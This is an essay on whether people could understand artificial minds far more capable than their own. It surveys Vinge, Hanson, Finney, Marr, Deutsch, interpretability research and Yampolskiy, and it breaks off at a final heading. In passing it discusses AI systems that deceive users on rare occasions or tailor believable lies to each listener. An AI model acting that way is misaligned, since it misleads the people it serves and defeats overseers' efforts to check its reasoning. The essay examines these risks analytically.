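# Could People Understand Artificial Minds Far More Capable Than Their Own?

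## What it would mean to understand a mind greater than our own

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including the design of better machines. Writers on artificial intelligence have argued ever since about what such a machine would do. A prior question is whether people could understand it. Could they explain what it does, predict how it will act and follow its reasons, or would its thinking be as incomprehensible to them as human thinking is to a goldfish?

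Some of the disagreement is about facts. Nobody has yet been able to examine a mind far more capable than our own, so the arguments rest on analogies with animals, theories of explanation and computation, how people already cope with machines too complicated for any one person to grasp, and, more recently, what researchers find inside AI systems. Much of the rest is about what "understand" means. Someone who says we will never understand such a mind may mean that nobody will ever hold all of it in their head, which is almost certainly true. Or they may mean that nobody will be able to say anything useful about what it will do next, which is a much stronger claim and needs a different argument.

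Artificial minds, or minds that are part human and part machine, may one day take over activities that people now carry out. If these successors kept human social traits and values, people would find them easier to understand.

### Vinge's claim and what became of it

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the bold claim famous. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he predicted that within thirty years people would create an intelligence greater than their own through AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biology. After that, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared this change to the rise of humankind and said the new era would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals.

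Vinge drew part of his evidence from his own trade, science fiction. He reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into it soon. This may be good evidence about forecasting, but it is weak evidence about understanding, because a novelist can fail to imagine something that he would understand if he met it.

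Five years later the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to critique the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each, as Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. An open debate followed from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. In his replies Vinge remarked that most of the doubters he had met before thought nobody could build a machine with human-level intelligence, while the 1998 commentators objected most often to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

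Vinge responded by reducing his position to two statements. The first was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome of a few more years of technical progress. The second was that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second is a much weaker claim than the wall, because "less understandable" is a comparison and leaves room for a great deal of understanding. It also describes only progress, meaning the inventions and changes that greater minds would bring about, and not the minds themselves. Vinge called this the mild form of his claim and thought it very credible.

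Vinge did not give up the strong form. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly, and Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this, only an intuition. Over the previous five or ten years, he had also grown more sympathetic to a milder picture of superhumanity, in which the self-aware part of the creature is no deeper than a human being but rests on vastly more capable unconscious processes. Such a creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. If that picture is right, people might follow its deliberations well enough but have no idea where its hunches came from.

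Hanson first took Vinge's revision as a concession, then found it somewhat disappointing. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, posted on 7 September, Hanson (1998) wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word". The milder phrase was hard to object to, and Hanson turned to timing. Nine days later, after Vinge had restated his two points, Hanson (1998) gave up on the exercise in *Singularity: Vinge responds*. He now thought that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. This seems a fair verdict on the mild claim, which few people would deny and which gives little guidance on what we could or could not know.

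Hanson (1998) raised the more interesting objection in *Incomprehensible Minds*, in July of that year, before the formal debate began. He argued that a mind as incomprehensible to us as we are to ants would imply a terrible failing of the sciences of mind, among which he counted AI, cognitive science, neuroscience and philosophy. Those sciences have developed many concepts for classifying and comparing the minds of people, animals and computers, and we can use these concepts to imagine a wide range of possible minds. Hanson granted that nobody can work out in detail how all these minds would interact, but that is the ordinary difficulty of prediction, which increases gradually. The incomprehensibility claim is stronger. It holds that the minds that end up mattering lie outside this range altogether, because describing them requires alien concepts, which matter to a machine's behaviour but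 which nobody can translate into terms a human could grasp. Hanson doubted that there were important ones. His argument does not rule them out, since a science that lacked such concepts would not notice the gap, but it does require those who believe in them to explain why translation should fail.

### Finney's butterfly

Hal Finney, a software developer on the same list, posted an argument against the analogy with animals in July 1998 and again as the September debate opened. The analogy holds that a posthuman, a successor far beyond present-day people, will be to us as we are to insects. On this view, we should expect to understand posthuman society no more than insects understand ours.

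Finney (1998) replied that insects probably don't understand anything. They may not be conscious, and they may be more like industrial robots than like us. But if insects understand nothing, their failure to understand human society isn't evidence of how far they are from us, because they don't understand flowers either. To draw a conclusion from the analogy, we would have to find something insects do have that serves them roughly as understanding serves us, and then see whether it fails when they encounter people.

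His candidate was a model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators, and can tell when it needs food or rest. Instinct may drive all of this, but the instinct embodies a model of the butterfly's surroundings that is accurate enough for it to survive. So the fair test is whether that model predicts human behaviour, in the model's own terms, about as well as it predicts the rest of the butterfly's world.

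Finney thought that a butterfly's whole theory of humanity, "possible threat", is true as far as it goes. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and they are right to, since some of the people who come near want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done even better, thriving around people and often harming them. Finney concluded that people could expect to predict some aspects of posthuman behaviour, those that can be stated at a level we grasp, "without coming anywhere close to truly understanding" the thoughts behind them. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning from general principles of selection and evolution might supply such predictions.

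This rules out "unknowable" as a blanket description, but it is less reassuring than it looks. Finney speaks of the aspects of human behaviour that insects "care about", which covers both what an insect's model represents and what determines whether the insect survives. A butterfly can dodge a net but has no response to the plough that turns its meadow into a wheat field, although the plough kills far more butterflies than collectors do. A model can therefore pass Finney's test by predicting everything it represents, and still leave its owner helpless against most of what a greater mind does. The insects that thrive beside us are also a biased sample, because the species whose models failed have died out.

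In reply to the July post, Kessell-Haak (1998) suggested that chimpanzees would make a better comparison, as they have fairly complex social behaviour and a simple sense of self. This brings back some of the pessimism that Finney had removed. A chimpanzee seems to understand some things in roughly our sense, so its failures to understand people are informative in a way that a butterfly's are not. It may read a keeper's mood correctly without knowing what a salary is or why the keeper goes home at five. But people can notice that a model has failed and build another within a few years, which neither animal does to any comparable extent.

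### Three ways to understand a washing machine

The butterfly's rule is a very crude abstraction. An abstraction is a description that drops most details of a system and keeps those needed to answer a given set of questions. The rule keeps only the size and movement of human beings, which is enough to decide whether to fly away. Different questions require different abstractions of the same thing, so "does she understand it?" often has no single answer.

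Whole understanding of a washing machine would mean that one person grasps every part of it and how the parts together produce its behaviour. That person would have to understand the windings of the motor, the program on the control chip, the chemistry of the detergent and the rubber of the door seal. Possibly nobody alive understands a modern washing machine this way.

Understanding at a level is much more common. It means that one person can explain and predict a machine's behavior using one abstraction, without using its lower-level details. The owner of a washing machine knows that it fills, heats, tumbles, drains and spins. That is enough for her to explain why a jumper shrank and to predict that a blocked drain will leave water in the drum. A repairer uses a finer abstraction of pumps, valves, sensors and error codes, but still treats the control chip as a sealed box.

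The manufacturer's staff may have shared understanding, which a group has when each part has someone who understands it and the group also understands how the parts connect. Suppose one engineer knows the pump thoroughly and another knows the control program, but neither knows that the program restarts the pump before a certain valve has closed, and the kitchen floods as a result. The group did not understand the machine, even though it had an expert on each part.

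Much of the 1998 argument looks different once we separate these three kinds of understanding. Whole understanding can fail even without a superhuman mind. In the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged, Damien Sullivan replied to Vinge that people already say no one understands the whole of a Boeing 747. When Hanson wrote that "given enough of us and enough time" people can understand just about anything important, he was claiming shared understanding for humanity, so one person's failure to understand something doesn't refute him. Finney's conclusion concerns understanding at a level, and the level is rather high and includes little detail. Anyone who believes in the opaque wall would have to show that all three kinds fail, and that no abstraction of a greater mind would let people answer any question they need to ask about it.

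### Explaining a mind and predicting it

Finney's test measured prediction, whereas Hanson was mostly concerned with concepts that explain. The two often go together, but either can occur alone. A dog can predict a walk when it sees the lead without being able to explain why people walk dogs. Explanation without prediction matters more here, and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is an example. It chose its moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions and scoring them. Its builders could explain this procedure completely, but they were far weaker players than the machine and generally could not have named its next move without running it. They could still predict, with some confidence, that it would beat nearly anyone.

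Anyone who claims to predict a mind has to specify whether they can predict its individual acts, its general pattern of behavior, or the outcome of its actions. In chess, the outcome was easier to predict than the moves that led to it.

David Marr, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in his book *Vision*, published in 1982 after his death, that understanding a system that processes information requires explaining it at three distinct levels. The first is what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The second is the procedure, which includes how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The third is the physical hardware that carries out the procedure.

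One of Marr's examples was a cash register. It adds prices because only addition fits what shoppers accept as fair: buying nothing costs nothing, the total does not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in one pile or two, and returning an item cancels its price. The register could store prices as decimal digits and add the columns from the right, or it could use binary numbers. Its parts could be toothed wheels or transistors. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so a person can know one of them well and another not at all. A customer needs only arithmetic to check the bill, while a technician who could measure the voltage at every transistor might not discover from the measurements that the register adds.

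The top level looks like the most promising place to start understanding a mind greater than ours. Deep Blue's onlookers understood a good deal about it just from knowing that it played to win, but they knew this because its designers had chosen the goal. If a mind gets its goals from training, or revises them itself, nobody can simply look them up. People may then be in the technician's position, with complete access to the hardware but no settled account of what it is computing or why. This is one reason for the interest in the values of successors.

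### What "greater" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of a superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition makes it natural to picture minds on a ladder, with insects near the bottom, then chimpanzees, then people, and the machine some rungs further up. Both the goldfish and the butterfly arguments use this picture.

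Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and argue that there is no principled way to list and weight all the possible goals and environments. For any formula that scored general intelligence, someone could construct another, about as plausible, that gave very different results. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's account of "savant" systems, which are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and expect AI to remain like this. They call this strange intelligence, in contrast to the familiar intelligence of beings that think as we do.

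Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of programs that classify images, which can label a picture absurdly after changes too small for people to see. They cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showing that the programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see. This counts against critics who have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. On this reading, the mistakes come from an alien method, much as optical illusions come from ours.

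The objection does not fully defeat Bostrom's definition. A system that beat people by a wide margin at every task would be greater however the tasks were weighted, even without a single scale of intelligence. The dispute is about whether machines will come anywhere near this, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel only predict that they will not, because machines' underlying architecture is so different from ours. Their argument does weaken the inference from how far apart two minds rank to how well one can understand the other. If minds do not fall on a single scale, it makes more sense to ask which parts of a mind people can understand, and at what level.

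It also separates being greater from being strange. An octopus is stranger to us than a dog, but not because it is more intelligent. *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes a mind that is greater without being strange, a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. People might fail to keep up with such a mind, but they should be able to follow its notes given enough time. Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

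Any such gap depends on the observer, who may also change. Michael Lorrey argued in the September debate that the singularity is only a horizon, which people never reach because it recedes as they amplify their own intelligence. In a post included in the selection by Finney and colleagues, Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it that way, although he doubted that much of the original person's identity would survive the change. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a very large step, something like the one from a chimpanzee to a human. He thought the human mind's innate flexibility had been enough to cope with past horizons but very likely would not be enough for this one.

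## The argument that people can understand anything that can be explained

Vinge doubted that the human mind would be flexible enough to understand what comes next. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, disagrees. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can understand anything that has an explanation, no matter who finds the explanation first. If this claim, known as explanatory universality, is true, a greater mind may know a great deal that we don't, but we could eventually understand any of it.

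Deutsch was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that our brains may be unable to understand some aspects of reality, just as a chimpanzee's brain can't understand quantum theory. Deutsch thinks the comparison fails, for a reason drawn from the theory of computers.

### One machine that can imitate any other

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a paper tape divided into squares. It reads one square at a time and follows a table of rules. Each rule specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, given the symbol it reads and its current internal state. A machine that adds one to a row of strokes needs only two rules: if the square has a stroke, move right; if it is blank, write a stroke and stop. Machines with longer tables can multiply, sort names or play chess.

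Turing showed that a single machine of this kind can do the work of all the others. If someone writes another machine's table of rules on its tape, it can follow those rules one at a time and do whatever the other machine would do. This property, called Turing universality, is why one laptop can serve as a calculator, a typewriter and a chess opponent without any new parts. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow such a table too, and Turing modelled his machine on a person doing sums.

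Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that no step-by-step procedure can compute anything that a universal machine cannot. The thesis is not a theorem, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea, but nobody has produced an accepted counterexample. Deutsch goes further and treats universality as a law of physics that covers every physical object, including brains. In *The Deutsch Files II*, a 2024 conversation with the investor Naval Ravikant, he said that computers built by aliens from Alpha Centauri could be faster and have more memory than ours, "but that's it", unless quantum theory is wrong.

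### Deutsch's dilemma

The book and the interviews he has given since contain an argument that can be set out in seven steps.

1. To understand something is to have a good explanation of it, and an explanation is a form of information.
2. Physical objects can process information in only one basic way, by computation of the kind Turing described.
3. A human brain is a universal computer. Apart from limits of memory and speed, it can run any program that any other mind can run.
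4. Suppose aliens claim to know something that people cannot grasp. Then people must lack either memory and speed or the right program.
5. If people lack memory and speed, they can add them, as they already do with writing and computers and may one day do with brain implants.
6. If people lack a program, the aliens could give it to them to run.
7. So nothing that the aliens can explain is permanently beyond people.

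"Program" here includes knowledge and ways of thinking as well as software. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, an episode of his podcast, Sam Harris (2016) asked why such an alien should have any more success teaching us than Deutsch would have teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch replied that the chicken's neurons are probably fast enough but that, unlike people, it lacks memory and the knowledge of how to learn a language or what an explanation is.

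Someone might object that the aliens have a special organ for their concepts, which no amount of memory or software could replace. Deutsch discussed this objection in *David Deutsch*, another podcast interview, with Dwarkesh Patel. Even if mathematical insight depended on a special piece of brain, he argued, that piece would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the same signals could replace it. This is a good reply if everything relevant that a brain does is computable, which step 2 assumes.

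In the book, Deutsch is harsher with anyone who says we may be "qualitatively unable" to understand what other minds can. He says this amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable, and is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural", no better than the Greek myths. But Rees's aliens can explain the thing in question, so on Rees's view the world is explicable, though not to us. Deutsch's conclusion follows only if he assumes that every explaining mind can grasp whatever another mind can explain, which is what he set out to show.

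Deutsch's remarks about chimpanzees show how much the dilemma leaves out. He guesses that very fine surgery could put the knowledge of how to learn language into a chimpanzee's brain and turn the animal into a person, although he thinks it would be immoral to try. If so, a chimpanzee also lacks only memory and a program, and by the same reasoning quantum theory is not permanently beyond chimpanzees, though this is of little use to a chimpanzee that hasn't had the surgery. On Deutsch's account, people differ from chimpanzees in already having the program for creating and learning explanations, so they need only teaching. He told Nautilus, a science magazine, that genes can hold knowledge only of things that affected whether the genes spread, whereas explanatory knowledge is universal.

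Turing's work doesn't establish this further claim. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared Deutsch's idea of explanation with a standard mathematical model of learning, called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). In that model, a learner sees examples and then predicts new cases drawn from the same source, like a student who studies for an exam by solving last year's problems. Einstein's kind of learning, by contrast, extended to phenomena unlike anything yet observed. Aaronson called finding a convincing mathematical model of learning by explanation "an outstanding open problem". So there is a developed theory of what makes a computer universal, but no comparable theory of what would make an explainer universal.

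### A clerk who does not know what he is computing

Step 6 moves from running a program to understanding what it does, but a person can run a program without understanding it. For example, a clerk might receive two numbers and a card of instructions. Following the card, he divides the larger number by the smaller and notes the remainder. He then divides the smaller number by that remainder, and keeps dividing each divisor by the new remainder until there is no remainder. He hands in the last number he divided by. Given 1,071 and 462, he gets remainders of 147, 21 and 0, so he hands in 21.

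The clerk's customer, a tiler with a floor of 1,071 by 462 centimetres, now knows the largest square tile that will cover the floor without cutting. The clerk has found the largest number that divides both measurements, but he doesn't know that, and he couldn't say why the method works. He wouldn't notice a misprint on the card, and he wouldn't know how to adapt the procedure to three numbers to find the largest cubes that would exactly fill a box. If he had a card from a superhuman mind instead, he could produce its answers without understanding any of them.

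The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Some of his critics replied that the man, the book and the paper together make up a system that does understand Chinese. Even if they are right, their reply doesn't help here, because we want to know whether the man understands.

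Deutsch would agree about the clerk, since he draws the same distinction. He described to Ravikant an arrangement of dominoes in which one domino never falls because of a fact about prime numbers. Someone could follow every collision and correctly predict that this domino will stay up without knowing anything about primes. He also said that the mathematician David Hilbert wrote down the equations of general relativity after hearing Einstein lecture on the problem, but did not understand them.

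Deutsch's examples of augmented brains suggest how he would defend step 6. We would need the program that makes the aliens understand, and we would run it in our own brains, unlike the clerk, who keeps his program on a card. Deutsch thinks human understanding is already a program running on neurons, none of which understands anything. If so, a brain that ran the aliens' program would understand what they understand.

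This answers the clerk's case, but it leaves open who would be doing the understanding. Unless the new program connects with what the person already knows, remembers and wants, the brain may just house a second mind that understands in the person's place. Ordinary teaching makes these connections slowly, by building each new idea on older ones. Nobody has shown that a person could absorb every possible program this way, so the hard part of the aliens' gift may be translating the program into a form the person can absorb.

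### A day that lasts 2,700 years

A slow universal machine can do whatever a fast one can, but Turing's result doesn't guarantee that it will finish soon enough to be useful. Deutsch treats speed and memory as the only two caveats, but both are large.

Harris asked him about machines that are no more intelligent than we are but think a million times faster. Each day such a machine worked on a problem, it would do the equivalent of 24 million hours of human thought. A person thinking day and night would need about 2,700 years to match one day of that work. At forty hours a week and fifty weeks a year, it would take 12,000 years, or three hundred careers of forty years each.

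People might not have to repeat all of that work. General relativity took Einstein years to find, but a good student can learn it in months because the teacher leaves out the dead ends. If the material can be divided, three hundred people might also split it up and reach a shared understanding within one career. But even without dead ends, the shortest adequate explanation of some things might take 12,000 years to read, and a better teacher could not shorten it.

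Deutsch accepts that people cannot do some tasks for this reason. He told Patel that many instances of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he argues that we can share in the speed of fast machines. Before anyone can build a machine that gets thousands of years ahead of us in a week, he told Harris, there will be machines that get one year ahead, and the same technology will provide add-ons for our brains. If the machines are only five years ahead, he thinks we can still learn their ideas and argue with them.

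Harris asked what would happen if building the fast machine turned out to be easier than connecting it to a brain. Deutsch thought this was "a bit implausible" but gave no strong reason why the two technologies should arrive together. AI systems already produce code and mathematics faster than people can read them, but nobody has a device that makes a brain think faster. Step 5 may be true about what physics permits, but it is little help in predicting what people will understand in any particular decade.

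### After the upgrade

Even if the add-ons arrive, they may not vindicate the original claim. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a summary of a blog post critical of Deutsch, objects that radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence, so an argument that relies on it is no longer about human intelligence.

A woman might use implants to add memory and processing power little by little, until her original brain does a thousandth of her thinking and she can understand the aliens. Her sister, who refused the implants, asks her what the aliens are saying and cannot follow the answer. Deutsch can count the first sister as a success, but the second still cannot understand the aliens and can no longer understand her sister either.

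Deutsch replies that people have always augmented themselves. Language and writing increased human memory and let several people work on one problem, and he quotes Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Nobody says that a physicist who needs paper doesn't understand her own calculation. If someone who relies on a notebook can still understand, it is hard to say at what point relying on an implant would change that.

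He also uses the word "people" broadly. He told Nautilus that any beings who can create new explanations "are like us in the most important way", and he told Harris that AIs would be people too. In that sense, the augmented sister is still a person. But this broad sense makes his claim much less interesting to anyone asking whether human beings could follow a greater mind, because "people can understand anything" could be true even if only AIs could understand some things.

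The pencil supports Deutsch's argument better than the implant does. A physicist writes down the intermediate steps so that she can check them, correct mistakes and continue reasoning, and at the end she can explain the result herself. If an implant did nearly all the thinking, she might not be able to. Deutsch's argument does not establish the narrower claim that would settle the question, which is that human beings can understand anything using tools that leave them recognisably the same.

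### Being able to understand and actually understanding

Harris also asked Deutsch to imagine that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ above 100, and that all the survivors' descendants had IQs of 100. He asked whether Turing's ideas would have been beyond the people of such a world. Deutsch rejected the premise about IQ, but said that something like this nightmare had happened for almost the whole of human existence. In Deutsch's view, people always had the capacity for science, but their culture kept them from using it. He said the species was between 50,000 and 200,000 years old and had made no noticeable progress for nearly all of that time. So one can accept explanatory universality and still expect people to fail to understand greater minds for a very long time.

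The Scientific American blog post *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* says it is delusional to hope that science will keep making the world more comprehensible. Deutsch does hope for this, though he told Harris that "nothing is guaranteed". The post is criticizing a forecast, whereas Deutsch's argument concerns only what people are able to understand.

Patel pressed Deutsch on differences between individuals. He said that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans fall into the lowest level of a national literacy survey and cannot total a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, except for people with real brain damage. He said the others lack software, which may mean a whole culture of logic and mathematics as well as a few facts, and they may not want to go through the process of acquiring it. He compared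 them to his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that hardware matters. Deutsch thought the cause could be some unidentified trait that the twins share and that affects how adults treat them.

That is possible, but he had no evidence for such a trait. The exchange also shows how hard it would be to find a counterexample. If someone fails to understand an idea after years of effort, Deutsch can always say that they lacked the right software or enough motivation. He told Patel that his view is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could prove wrong. Instead, he demands that anyone who proposes a limit explain why it exists, because otherwise "perhaps we simply can't" could be said of anything. Hanson made a similar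 demand of people who believe in alien concepts.

It is fair to ask for an explanation of any claimed limit on understanding, though a limit may be real even if no one has explained it. Deutsch accepts limits that have been proved, such as the fact that no computer can evaluate certain functions in every case. If a law of physics contained such a function, he said, we could not always calculate its predictions, but we could write the law down and understand its properties. Other impossibility results might weaken his argument more.

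### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) restate Deutsch's idea as a conjecture about AI systems. They point out that mechanistic interpretability research, which explains a neural network's behaviour by the causal steps inside it, can succeed only if people can understand most of what it finds.

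Let M be the set of the machine's concepts and H the set of the human interpreter's concepts. The machine and the human can communicate using the concepts that are in both sets. If every concept in M were also in H, a person could immediately understand all the concepts the machine computes with. The difficulty is with the concepts that are in M but not in H.

Many of those may only be unfamiliar. Suppose a network that predicts hospital admissions uses a quantity that combines age, grip strength and number of prescriptions. A doctor who has never combined these might look at a few dozen patients who score highly, recognise them as frail, and start using the idea herself. The concept has then moved into H. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concepts" for those that no effort or good explanation could bring into H. An example might be a quantity that mixes ten thousand measurements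 and has no shorter description. The doctor could calculate it from a list, but she would be in the clerk's position.

They conjecture that AI systems built on neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism restates this as a claim about what people can understand. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, as long as the intelligence belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". Its weak form replaces "everything" with "most", which might mean most of the variation in the system's behaviour.

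The strong form allows people sufficient time, memory devices, other cognitive tools, and good, concise explanations to help them understand the machine. Deutsch allows roughly the same aids, and the same worry about time applies, because "sufficient" has no upper limit. The principle implies that suitable explanations exist, but it sets no limit on how long people would take to find them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define the explanatory complexity class, though they have in mind something like Turing universality, in which some minds could understand any other mind in the same class. Without a definition, it is hard to judge how bold the principle is. The strong form is close to true by definition if the class contains only minds that resemble ours in the relevant way, but it is nearly as ambitious as Deutsch's original claim if the class contains every mind that anyone could build.

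The weak form is easier to believe but may be less useful than it looks. A researcher could account for 99 per cent of the variation in a system's behaviour and still not know why it deceives its users on rare occasions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that what counts as a good explanation depends on what people want to do with it, and that a guarantee of safety may require more precision than rough monitoring. For someone who needs such a guarantee, the size of the part that people can't understand matters less than which behaviour it includes.

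They provide "no arguments for the truth of Explanatory Optimism" and leave arguments, proofs and refutations of the conjecture to others. They argue that interpretability research depends on it, and that a convincing case against even the weak form should lead researchers to consider changing direction. But the research's dependence on the conjecture is not evidence that it is true. They write that if it is true, machine knowledge can become human knowledge, and that people may live in a world built on knowledge no human understands if they don't manage this.

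Ayonrinde and Jaburi asked complexity theorists, philosophers and others to formalise the two forms and then prove them. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have done either, or to have refuted the principle by name. Related formal work exists, such as *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026), which uses the lengths of programs. Even with good definitions, the principle would probably be hard to refute. Researchers who look inside networks can report a concept they have failed to translate, but to show that it is alien, they would have to rule out every translation someone might find later.

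## Arguments that parts of a greater mind must stay beyond us

Deutsch asks anyone who proposes a limit on human understanding to explain why it exists. Several writers have offered explanations, some based on mathematics and others on how human thought is structured.

### A loan refused for a hundred reasons

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) makes two claims about advanced AI systems. The first, "unexplainability", is that some of their decisions can't be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second, "incomprehensibility", is that for some of their decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. Taken literally, these claims are nearly equivalent, but he argues for them differently. He bases unexplainability on the size of the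 decision and thinks it would hold even if the listener were another AI, whereas he bases incomprehensibility on the limits of human listeners.

His main example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. If the bank sends her all hundred, with the weight given to each, she learns nothing useful. If it sends only the top one or two, the explanation is inaccurate, because the other facts also contributed and could have changed the result. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network just adds up points and approves any total above zero. Her income adds 30 points and her late payments subtract 10, so the two most important facts alone would get her approved with 20 points. But the other 98 facts subtract 0.3 points each, or 29.4 altogether, so her total is minus 9.4 and the bank refuses her.

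To turn this into a proof, Yampolskiy treats explaining as a kind of compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model but keep everything relevant to the decision, like a compressed file from which a computer can recover the original exactly. No method can shorten every string of digits this way. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so the eight can't each have a different shorter one. The same is true for strings of any length.

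That much is a theorem, but it shows only that some strings cannot be compressed. Yampolskiy does not show that any decision an AI makes corresponds to one of them. Compressibility is also a poor measure of how well something can be explained. AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017, started with only the rules of Go and learned to play better than any human by playing against itself. Its network had millions of weights, but in principle anyone could regenerate them from the rules, the learning program and the starting numbers for its random choices, which together are far shorter. The network is therefore highly compressible, but having the short version does not help anyone understand its play. Conversely, a lecturer who adds examples and diagrams to a proof makes it longer but easier to follow.

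*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that any explanation simpler than the model must make some error. But the theorem shows only that the error is greater than zero, so it allows for a simpler explanation that is wrong on just one input in a billion.

The mortgage applicant may not need a complete account. She probably wants to know what would have changed the decision. If each extra £1,000 of income earns 2 points, then "you would have been approved with £5,000 more" is exactly true, though it mentions only one fact out of a hundred. A real network combines its inputs in more complicated ways, but the bank can still find such an answer by changing her income and running the network again. "Completely accurate" has no clear meaning until someone specifies which question the explanation should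 answer. If the question is what every part of the network contributed, Yampolskiy is right that no short answer is enough.

He also switches between two ideas of what an explanation should do. In the mortgage case, it has to describe how the machine reached its decision. In his discussion of incomprehensibility, an ideal explanation proves that the decision was correct. His example is a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. A strong player could check this, so the example counts against his conclusion that no "non-trivial explanation" can be both accurate and understandable. The player still wouldn't know how the program found the move, but might not care.

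Yampolskiy adds, correctly, that some proofs are too long for anyone to survey. He also argues that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem makes some decisions impossible to explain. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy compares decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, which would mean that some decisions have no explanation. He admits that this translation may not preserve what the decisions are about, and that is a serious problem for the argument. We can always prove that a certain program refused a certain loan, because the record of the computation proves it. It may be impossible to prove that the refusal was the best possible decision, but then the machine couldn't prove it from the same axioms either.

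He considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain. He thinks people should discourage this, since such a machine would sometimes pass over the best decision, possibly reducing safety. He doesn't estimate by how much. A bank or hospital might well accept slightly worse decisions if it could check them.

### An IQ of 250

Yampolskiy argues that people could not follow a superintelligence, relying more on intelligence tests than on proofs. He predicts that people could not understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored so high, and he thinks the practical limit may be much lower. As evidence that different subjects demand different levels of ability, he reports that applicants to American graduate programmes in mathematics average 163 on the quantitative part of the entrance exam, while applicants in history average 148.

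This is an assertion, and the number adds no support for it. An IQ score ranks a person against other people. The average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15, so 250 is ten standard deviations above the average. On the usual bell curve, about one person in 10<sup>23</sup> would score that high, and only about 10<sup>11</sup> people have ever lived. So the absence of anyone with an IQ of 250 follows from how the scale works, and it isn't evidence about concepts, which do not have IQs. The exam scores show who applies to study mathematics, but not what the historians could learn if they had to. An IQ score also doesn't measure what a group could work out with computers and fifty years.

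The number reflects a more ordinary observation, that explanations often fail when the listener knows or can do much less than the speaker. Yampolskiy describes what adults tell a child who asks where babies come from. Some say that a seed from the father joins an egg from the mother, and others say that the stork brings them. He treats both as things people resort to when they can't give the real explanation. But the first answer is a crude simplification of the truth, from which a child could work out why she looks like both her parents, while the second is false. A superintelligence that simplified its reasons for us might give either kind of answer, and like the child, we might struggle to tell which we had been given.

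Yampolskiy also worries that an AI could tailor believable lies to what it knows about each listener. This seems to merit more concern than the IQ barrier because it doesn't depend on an impossibility theorem, and people can be deceived even about things they are able to understand.

He concedes that people and superintelligent machines would belong to the same class of computer in theory, given infinite time, but holds that they would belong to different classes in practice. Deutsch could agree with that. Their disagreement would then be about how much time, memory and help people will have, which no argument about IQ can settle.

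### Eight states, four states and a lamp

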